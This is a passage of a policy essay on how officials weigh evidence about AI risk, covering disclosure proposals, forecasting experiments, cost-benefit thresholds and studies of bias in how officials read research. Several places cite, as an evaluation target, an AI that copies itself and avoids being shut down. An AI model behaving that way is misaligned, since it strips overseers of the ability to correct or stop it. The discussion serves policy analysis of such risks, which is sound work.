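- Developers would also report on their own risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
- Authorities would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers.
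- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

Companies have a reason not to record dangers in writing unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later help an opposing lawyer win a case. If records are voluntary, a company that keeps them takes on a legal risk that less careful competitors avoid.

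One could object that the rules would burden developers and could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that leading labs have already promised to do many of these things, and that heavier regulation would follow only if policymakers decided, based on the new information, that they needed it. I find the second reply more convincing than the first. They call the downside of a mistaken registration requirement "practically negligible", which is probably right. But an independent risk assessment costs much more than filling in a registration form, and a small developer may not have promised to do any of these things. Disclosure can also reveal useful secrets to rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of METR's evidence.

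The history that Casper and colleagues present is less helpful to an official. They show that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and they set old statements from those debates beside recent ones about AI. The resemblance is striking, but an argument can be sound even if dishonest people once used it. Hiscott (2025) makes much the same case in *Smokescreen*, but also notes that the comparison is limited because some leading figures in AI publicly warn about the risks of their own products.

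Bommasani's group and Casper's want many of the same things from governments now. Both favour outside testing, more disclosure and help for independent researchers, as did the report that California's governor commissioned after he vetoed an AI safety bill. The two groups differ in how readily they would compel companies, and perhaps in how soon they would support a substantive restriction. Casado also asks for "real, thorough research on marginal risk", but his article proposes no rule requiring companies to supply the data.

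### What more evidence would change

All of this assumes that better evidence would bring the experts closer together. The best test so far is a Forecasting Research Institute experiment, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

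For eight weeks, the sceptical and concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The discussion accounted for only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

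Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would shift their beliefs. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar body would find, before 2030, that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, which are a large part of the public debate, were not strong cruxes.

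The groups' forecasts were much closer on longer-term questions. Sceptics saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and concerned participants saw 88%. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI, such as the loss of half the population, and concerned participants saw 40%. But the groups still disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median estimate of 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

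These dates reflected different ideas about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They would have taken a real demonstration of dangerous capabilities more seriously. The concerned participants gave theoretical arguments more weight, and started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. A report built on theory could therefore seem like strong evidence to one adviser and almost none to another, even if both read it carefully.

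The experiment had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how officials or more typical experts would respond. But its result fits that of the institute's earlier and larger tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in that tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. The tournament's first results have not favoured either side.

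An official who puts off a decision until these experts agree may therefore wait a very long time. Testing for dangerous capabilities still looks worthwhile, because it was one of the few things that members of both groups said would change their minds.

### Whether officials should use the probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine the record of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. But extinction by AI resembles nothing in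 the past, and nobody has a reliable theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record can't make that judgement more credible, as it normally would. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1% and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Their scores would still be almost identical, because their forecasts differ only on very rare events, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

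Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if a democratic government wants to stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, it has to give the people who would lose by it reasons they can examine. A forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard. They would let officials use forecasts of nearer events, such as effects on jobs, and they recommend policies that would do some good even if the extinction risk were negligible.

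Molly Hickman, who worked on the experiment with the 22 participants and later joined the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. She counts "negligible" as a forecast, along with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks how large that increase would be. Ezra Karger, who helped run both of the institute's studies, makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He observes that congressional hearings already assume the risks are large enough to matter, but the people speaking rarely say what figure they have in mind.

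Hickman's main example is less persuasive. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the crowd forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70%, while commentators contradicted one another. This shows that numerical forecasts can help people follow a crisis. But there had been many earlier invasions, and the answer came within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of extinction have neither past cases nor quick feedback.

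One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised a more serious objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should work whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it is a choice about how much proof to require, and it doesn't follow from the forecasts being unreliable.

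In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests asking experts for more than one number. Lohn imagines a die with only three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. The plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, but that would leave out the degree of ignorance, which the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures.

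An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, 25% for and 75% against. Or she might have almost none, 0.1% for and 0.3% against, and be ignorant about the other 99.6%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and against it. The answers won't settle what to do, but learning that an expert is 99.6% ignorant gives an official a good reason to pay for research.

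### Setting a threshold

One sceptic in the 2023 experiment wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis shows when this is right. An official should act if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of that expected loss the policy would avert, and C is the cost of the policy. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the lowest probability that justifies acting, which is C ÷ (L × r).

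Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of a demanding policy (L = 1000, C = 1), and the policy would avert a tenth of the expected loss (r = 0.1). The threshold for acting is then a 1% probability of catastrophe. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% would reject the policy and a concerned expert who puts it at 20% would support it, so the official has to decide whom to believe. If another policy did as much good at a twentieth of the cost, the threshold would fall to 0.05%, and both experts would support it.

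| Policy (L = 1000) | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (r) | Threshold | Expert at 0.1% | Expert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 1 | 10% | 1% | Reject | Act |
| Cheap and equally effective | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05% | Act | Act |
| Cheap but weak | 0.05 | 0.1% | 5% | Reject | Act |
| Extremely costly | 30 | 10% | 30% | Reject | Reject |

The figures are invented, but they show that two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 200 can sometimes agree on what to do. A low cost doesn't guarantee agreement, though. A registration rule costs little, but it may avert very little harm by itself, in which case the experts disagree again. Casper and colleagues would answer that the rule's main benefit is the information it provides for later decisions, which the formula doesn't count.

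The formula has other gaps. It treats p as fixed, although p depends on what governments do. Some of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because policymakers had begun to pay attention, so an official who relaxed because of the lower figure could raise the risk again. The formula assumes that the policy reduces the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase the danger, r is negative and no value of p would justify the restrictions. The formula also leaves out how costs are distributed, and the developers who bear most of them may not accept a favourable total as justification.

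L causes a different problem, because people who count all the humans who might ever live can make the loss from extinction so large that almost any probability justifies almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. An official who uses the formula needs to limit L and defend that limit as a moral judgement.

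The most important omission for the evidence dilemma is the value of waiting. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of how informative a good crux could be, a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance that a warning sign will appear at 20%. His estimate will rise to 3.37% if the sign appears and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. Under the demanding policy in the table, his expected net gain from acting now is zero, because the benefit and the cost are both 1. If he waits, he has a 20% chance of seeing the sign and acting, with a benefit of 3.37 and a cost of 1. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.47 to him (0.2 × 2.37).

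That assumes the policy will work equally well later. If the delay cut the share of the loss the policy averts from 10% to below about 3%, the policy would no longer be worth its cost even after the warning sign, and he would gain nothing by waiting. In a matching example, a concerned expert starts with an estimate of 25%, which could fall to 6.2% or rise to 29.7%. She would act on any of those figures, so she can only lose by waiting.

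Officials can sometimes work around this disagreement by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger action. A legislature could pass a law that requires testing now and imposes a restriction if an independent evaluator finds, for example, that a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptic, who thinks the restriction will probably never apply, could support this law, and so could the concerned expert, who expects it to apply soon.

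## Do officials judge a report by its content or by the name on it?

Deciding in advance what evidence would trigger action only helps if officials then read the evidence and weigh it properly. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tested whether civil servants and politicians do this, usually by changing only one feature of a report. Most of the experiments concerned subjects such as minimum wages, schools and evictions, so applying their results to AI takes some care.

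### The same text under another name

Civil servants may not know, or may not admit, how much a name sways them. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, tested this without asking them directly. Doberstein gave policy analysts in the provincial government summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax arrangement that lets couples share income to reduce their bill. The analysts rated each summary on a four-step scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". Half saw the real authors' names, while the other half read the same summaries with the names randomly switched.

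The Fraser Institute, a right-leaning Canadian think tank, wrote one text on the effects of raising British Columbia's minimum wage. Analysts who saw it under the institute's name gave it the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%, according to Doberstein's own account in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* Analysts rated a text by University of Toronto economists very highly under its real name, but the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when it carried the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

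These figures are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50% of analysts find a text credible, the odds are 1 to 1, and a 300% rise makes them 4 to 1, or 80% of analysts. The number of people who change their rating depends on how many found the text credible to begin with, as these invented starting points show:

| Share who find the text credible at first | After a 300% rise in the odds | After a 68% fall in the odds |
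|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 24% |
| 80% | 94% | 56% |

The two effects are also closer in size than they look. A rise of nearly 300% multiplies the odds by almost four, while a fall of 68% divides them by about three.

Overall, the analysts gave academics the most credibility, think tanks less, and advocacy groups that publish research, such as the Canadian Labour Congress, the least. Doberstein replicated this finding in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), which describes the replication, confirmed that analysts give much less credibility to sources they see as ideological. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports a total of 701 analysts in four provinces.

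Doberstein thinks analysts are prudent to doubt organisations whose findings always suit their politics. But he told UBC Okanagan News (*Do think-tanks matter?*, 2016) that many analysts were "in essence giving academics a free pass", although academics also have biases and sometimes leave awkward results unpublished.

The experiment can't show that the analysts were wrong to trust some names more than others. Someone who believes that 80% of university studies and 50% of think-tank studies are sound should trust the same page more under a university's name. The name is evidence about the many things a short excerpt leaves out, such as how carefully the authors collected their data. An analyst with the whole report and a week to check it would need the name less, so the experiment may overstate how much names matter in careful work. It may understate their effect in a busy office, where an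 analyst who distrusts the Fraser Institute can leave its report unread.

### Who gets the meeting

An official has to agree to look at a report before its content can persuade them. In *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson (2018) studied this first step with government officials in Peru. They had built a website summarising more than 400 randomised trials of development programmes, and in July and August 2017 students offered to visit officials and demonstrate it. Some students were Americans from Brigham Young University, and the others were Peruvians with similar qualifications. The researchers randomly assigned each official to a student, who stated his or her nationality at first contact.

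The analysis covered 2,251 officials. They replied positively to 13.9% of the Americans' approaches and 6.4% of the Peruvians', although both groups offered the same website. The Americans held meetings with 7.2% of the officials they contacted, and the Peruvians with 4.3%. Mentioning that colleagues had already shown interest made no clear difference.

A fairly small group of students sent all the invitations, so a few unusually persuasive or clumsy students could have affected the gap. Officials also seemed to refuse Peruvians more often, but the researchers suspected that one student had misreported her refusals and were still checking those figures. Most importantly, agreeing to a meeting doesn't mean believing what you hear in it, and a visiting American may simply have been more of a novelty.

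Officials favoured local sources over foreign ones when they had to choose a programme. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked officials and development-bank staff to choose between programmes to get more children into school. The government participants mostly ran or monitored programmes, as Vivalt explains in *How much do policymakers and policy practitioners weigh context and local expertise*. If a local expert recommended a programme, policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller, which is more than the total effect of most programmes. They would give up 6.4 points for a formal evaluation from the same country.

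These results are compatible with the Peruvian ones. An official may agree to a half-hour meeting with a visitor from a rich country out of respect for its universities, but still want to hear from someone local before spending money, because they then need to know whether the programme would work in their country. Many governments have no local expert to consult on AI risk. A ministry in Lima can find a Peruvian economist who knows Peruvian schools, but nobody in Peru has tested an unreleased frontier model.

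### Do good methods make a difference?

If officials rely on names because they can't judge research, they should also struggle to tell a strong study from a weak one. Researchers have tested this with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between made-up options whose features vary at random. Researchers can then measure how much each feature affects the choices.

The largest recent study is *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), from the People Lab, a research group at Harvard. In November 2025, the researchers showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or burnout among city staff. Most of the officials were managers or front-line staff, and only 2.5% held elected office. A table compared each pair on 15 features, and the officials chose which programme, if either, they would recommend.

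| Change in the description | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| From no effect to a large effect | 28 percentage points |
| From unfavourable to favourable local politics | 8.9 |
| From high to low cost | 5.7 |
| From needing new processes to using existing ones | 5.4 |
| From a statistically insignificant result to a significant one | 4.2 |
| From 20 participants to 5,000 | 3.2 |
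| From a focus group to a randomised experiment | 2.2 (possibly due to chance) |

The last row is the most worrying, because officials were about as impressed by a large effect from a focus group as by one from a randomised experiment. The focus group was a guided discussion among people who had taken part in the programme, which few researchers would accept as proof that the programme reduced evictions. The experiment compared people the evaluators had picked by lot with similar people they hadn't picked.

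Officials rated research with a large effect as more trustworthy than research with a null result, by about a third of a standard deviation, even though the methods were the same. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

The wording of the result mattered too. In the housing version, 6% of renters in an imaginary city faced eviction. A programme that cut this to 4.5% could be described as reducing evictions by 25% or by 1.5 percentage points. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they read the percentage change rather than the percentage-point change. AI evaluators face the same choice of wording. If a model raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 1% to 1.5%, its developer can report an increase of half a percentage point while a campaigner reports an increase of 50%, and both are accurate.

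The findings may not generalize, because only 0.7% of the 227,721 people the researchers emailed replied, and 72% of those who replied were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The participants may also have assumed that bad studies had been removed before the tables were made. The tables never named an author, so the experiment can't show whether a respected university would have mattered more than a large effect.

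Nakajima (2021) found something similar among American state and local education officials. They preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational research, in which researchers compare groups they didn't create. Officials seem to understand the value of a large sample, but fewer seem to take into account that people who choose to join a programme may differ from those who don't, which is the main reason for running an experiment.

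### How officials change their minds

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured what people believed before and after seeing new results. They surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video. About a fifth were government officials, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were split almost evenly between development-agency staff and researchers.

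Participants first estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, by spreading probability across a range of possible effects. They then saw two hypothetical study results and gave new estimates. At random, the results were better or worse than they had expected and came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with those of an ideal reader who follows this rule:

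new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k = (variance of the old belief) ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

A reader who is unsure of her own view, or who sees a precise study, has a k close to 1 and moves most of the way to the new result. Suppose she expects an increase of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study's estimate is 4 points. If the study's standard error is 0.5, k is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and she should move to 3.6. If the standard error is 2, k is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and she should move only to 2.4. A reader who ignored precision might move to 3 in both cases.

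The participants tended to make this last mistake, and they also changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Together these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reader with the same starting beliefs would, and to give a 95% range for the true effect that is 31% too narrow. The researchers in the sample did not do clearly better than the officials. But the officials started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

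An official with these habits would remember METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, and forget that the interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Vivalt and Coville found that people paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, which offers a partial remedy. It is harder to predict what officials would treat as good news about AI. A minister who has promised growth from AI might be too quick to believe a reassuring report, while one who has just founded a safety institute might prefer a finding that justifies it.

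Elected politicians did rather well in a Brazilian study. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited 764 local officials, nearly half of them mayors, at meetings of the country's National Confederation of Municipalities. The officials estimated how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills. They could then buy the result of a real study with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States.

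On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 for a study. They offered more for studies with 1,420 or 4,667 participants than for studies with 123 or 130, and the larger studies changed their estimates more. It made no difference whether a study came from the United States or a developing country. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates. Rough calculations suggested that the group still gave sample size too little weight.

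In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited about half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used them. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the average increase among all those invited was about four points.

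This is unusually good evidence that research can change what governments do, but the researchers concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Reminder letters are also cheap, bring in money and face no lobbying, so a mayor who adopts them risks much less than a legislator who votes to restrict AI. The session also had respected names behind it, since the mayors' own confederation hosted it and researchers from Harvard, Columbia and a leading Brazilian university took part. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether a think tank or a newspaper would have had the same effect.

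Unwelcome results may make officials less willing to pay for research. In a study published in 2024, Guglielmo Briscese and John List showed American policymakers that a popular incentive to open college savings accounts had made no difference. The policymakers lowered their opinion of the programme, but also became less interested in running experiments. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (2026), Briscese and List propose an experiment to find out why. One group would see another disappointing result, a second would see it with an explanation of why the study was reliable, and a control group would see no result. If the explanation restores interest in experiments, the officials had mainly distrusted the study; otherwise, they probably dislike being disappointed. That would suggest that governments may also become less willing to pay for tests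 of AI systems after unwelcome results.

### When an answer suits one side

In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey about information in local politics, and 954 took part. Some of them saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with two fictitious schools, and were asked which school had done better. The numbers worked out to 84% satisfied at one school and 75% at the other, so the question had only one right answer. Other councillors had a matching task about road maintenance.

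When the suppliers had neutral names, such as school A and school B, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on privatisation made no difference. Other councillors learned that one supplier was public and the other private. The researchers estimated that between 84% and 98% of this group answered correctly when the numbers supported their politics, but only 38% to 61% did when the numbers most contradicted their politics.

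Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one already prefers. The councillors' answers when the names were neutral show that they could do the arithmetic. Some may have relied on what they knew about public and private suppliers, but they were asked to judge only by the figures in front of them.

Giving councillors more evidence did not make them less biased. In a third task, they compared public and private rehabilitation centres using one, three or five sets of figures, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who favoured private provision and those who opposed it grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. Most of the increase came from supporters, who became better at finding the correct answer when it suited their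 views, while opponents hardly changed. The gap grew by about as much when the public centre was better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

The councillors were mostly part-time politicians with nothing at stake in the survey, and members of the public who took the same tests showed much the same bias. However, *Biased by Design?* summarises later research in which politicians resisted attempts to reduce the bias more than the public did and were more likely to double down on their beliefs.

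Legislators also rely on the names of their colleagues. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Adam Zelizer described an experiment in a southern American state legislature. He briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, choosing at random who received which information. The interviewer drew the hopeful lesson that legislators follow their best-informed colleagues and change course when those colleagues do. An AI analyst unknown to most of a legislature could still influence it by convincing the two or three members whom the others consult on technology.

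### Name, method and prior belief compared

None of these experiments varied both the author's name and the quality of the method. Doberstein changed only the names, and Spohn and colleagues changed only the methods. Comparing the two effects therefore means comparing studies that tested different people on different tasks.

| Study | Who took part | What had a large effect | What had little or no effect |
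|---|---|---|---|
| Doberstein | Canadian policy analysts | Author's name | Not tested |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Peruvian officials | Messenger's nationality | Interest from colleagues |
| Spohn and colleagues | American local officials | Size of the result | Evaluation method |
| Vivalt and Coville | Officials, agency staff and researchers | The result, especially if better than expected | Width of the confidence interval |
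| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors and local officials | The result, especially from a large study | Country of the study |
| Danish survey, 2014 | City councillors | Prior belief, once a political label appeared | Prior belief, under neutral names |

The name on a report seems to matter most when officials read something short, recognise the organisation and know its politics. All three were true in British Columbia, where an analyst could probably guess the conclusion of a Fraser Institute paper on the minimum wage without reading it.

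Sample size mattered more in Brazil than in the People Lab's experiment, possibly because of when officials saw the results. Brazilian officials learned a study's size and location and decided what it was worth to them before they saw its result. American officials saw the size and the result in the same table, along with 13 other features. Knowing the result may have led them to judge the study by it. The number of features is a less likely explanation, because the People Lab found in pilot surveys that tables with fewer than 10 features and tables with more than 20 led to similar choices. An office could therefore evaluate research better if staff assessed a study's method before seeing its conclusion, though neither experiment tested this.

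Prior beliefs had the strongest effect when a label turned an arithmetic problem into a question about privatisation. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in how officials judged evidence on early-childhood programmes and found little sign of it, although their sample was too small to rule it out. A politician's identity rarely depends on whether a particular programme improves test scores, even though parties may disagree about how much to spend on young children. This suggests that officials judge evidence most accurately before their parties have taken sides on what it should show.

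### What would change if the report were about AI risk

No experiment appears to have asked officials to rate the same AI-risk report under different names. The closest is a trial on AI policy more generally. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI-focused think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others, used as the comparison, described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical issue.

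Expert information increased engagement, such as clicks on links and webinar registrations, by 28% compared with a description of the organisation, and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the description, 6.4% would have responded to the expert information and 6.7% to the story. Schiff and Schiff treat expert information and stories as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and this held for both parties, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

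In a trial that Schiff and Schiff ran in late 2021, legislators clicked more often on links in emails with substantive content than in emails describing the sender. But every email came from the same think tank, so the trial can't show how the legislators would have treated a university or a company. Clicking a link also doesn't show that a legislator believed what it led to. And the trial took place a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had little reason to hold firm views about AI.

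The ranking from British Columbia may not apply to AI risk. Academics there benefited from a general belief that universities do careful, neutral work. But leading academics are on both sides of the argument about AI risk, so a university's name doesn't help an official choose between them. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the work. Much research on AI risk first appears as preprints, which researchers release before peer review, and an official who treats a university preprint like a journal article is trusting it too much.

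A lab's name on a report would probably both lower and raise officials' trust, because it signals a financial interest but also access to data that outsiders lack. In Doberstein's experiment, the name mainly affected how much analysts trusted the author, because anyone could study the minimum wage using public statistics. If a researcher put a university's name on Anthropic's description of an unreleased model, a careful official might trust it less, and would be right to, because the university is unlikely to have had access to the model.

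Many organisations in this field are also unfamiliar to officials. An analyst in British Columbia knows what to expect from the Fraser Institute, but a legislator may never have heard of METR or the AI Futures Project. Readers who don't recognise a name may rely on the type of organisation, or on whether a colleague vouches for it. They might even judge the content more carefully because they have nothing else to go on. The experiments give no clear reason to expect one of these responses over the others.

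Prior belief may come to matter more if AI becomes a party issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws in three states. Schiff describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and asks whether that will last. The Danish results suggest that, if it doesn't, a legislator could misread even a simple table of test results because it supports the other party's bill, and that five tables instead of one would not correct the mistake.

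A useful experiment would show officials four versions of a report that a chatbot helps amateurs to plan a biological attack, varying both the method and the name. Two versions would describe a randomised trial with several hundred volunteers, and two would describe interviews with a dozen people. One version of each would carry a university's name and the other an advocacy group's. If officials gave more credit to the university's interviews than to the advocacy group's trial, the name would outweigh the evidence. If they ranked both trials above both sets of interviews, they would be judging by content, even if they still gave the university some extra credit.

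In the meantime, an office could ask one analyst to assess a report's method with the names removed, and another to assess who wrote it and what data they had access to. The Danish councillors read their figures without political bias once the labels were gone, so removing names might help with AI reports too. It would work best for reports based on public benchmarks, which many groups could have written. If a report described how an unreleased Claude model behaved inside Anthropic, readers would quickly work out who wrote it.

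## Whose evidence reaches the people who make AI policy?

In the experiments on how officials judge research, researchers chose what the officials read. At work, officials read what companies, campaigners, colleagues and chatbots put in front of them, so much of the selection happens before they start reading. Some of that selection leaves a public record, especially in the written comments that American agencies collect before making rules.

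### Public comments

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, the law generally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also request information before they have a proposal. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used these submissions to find out what evidence people give agencies about AI. They collected 40 dockets, the files on individual proposals or requests, from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a guidance document or a report.

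The dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also excluded near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations. When tested against 101 hand-marked comments, the model found 81–90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about 80% of what it returned was correct.

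Simple rules, based mostly on web addresses and legal formats, sorted most of the 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. Another model, Claude Opus 5, used web searches to classify 2,714 citations that the rules didn't classify. The researchers kept its high-confidence answers, about half of the total, and classified the rest themselves. Over half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, and a fifth were to research articles.

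Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues compared commenters at equal length. Multiplying out their ratios gives these estimates:

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 times (possibly due to chance) |
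| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Per page, university comments cited about twice as many sources as business comments. Businesses also relied heavily on websites, citing only about 17 research articles and six legal sources for every 100 websites. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did. Companies may be describing their experience and leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

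Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. The share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, though the differences largely reflected the habits of particular organisations. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the preprints had passed peer review. An agency that relied on the others would have to review them itself.

More than half of the commenters in the self-citation analysis (55.8% of 779) cited their own organisation's work at least once, which does not add an independent source to their comment. But 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so no one sector was responsible.

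In Tran and colleagues' table, 40.3% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. This contradicts their discussion, where they write that businesses refer to their own research most often. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, although the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

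### What citation counts can't show about capture

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for companies gaining control over a regulator through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. AI companies cited less in their public comments than everyone else did, though one would expect them to cite more, and to cite more research, if they were using comments this way. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. They stress "alone" because they think industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

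Their result is good evidence against one version of the worry, but citations are a poor measure of technical information. A company can write 30 pages of figures about its own models without citing anything. Anthropic's Risk Report is on the company's own site, so a citation to it would probably count as a website, while a citation to a university preprint on the same subject would count as a research article. Some of the universities' eightfold lead may therefore be due to where people publish.

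The counts also don't show whether a comment uses its sources fairly. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers, Pielke's term for advisers who widen or clarify the choices, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But the study didn't record which policies the commenters supported. A campaign can cite court rulings, journal articles and newspapers in favour of a single bill, which would make it an issue advocate rather than an honest broker.

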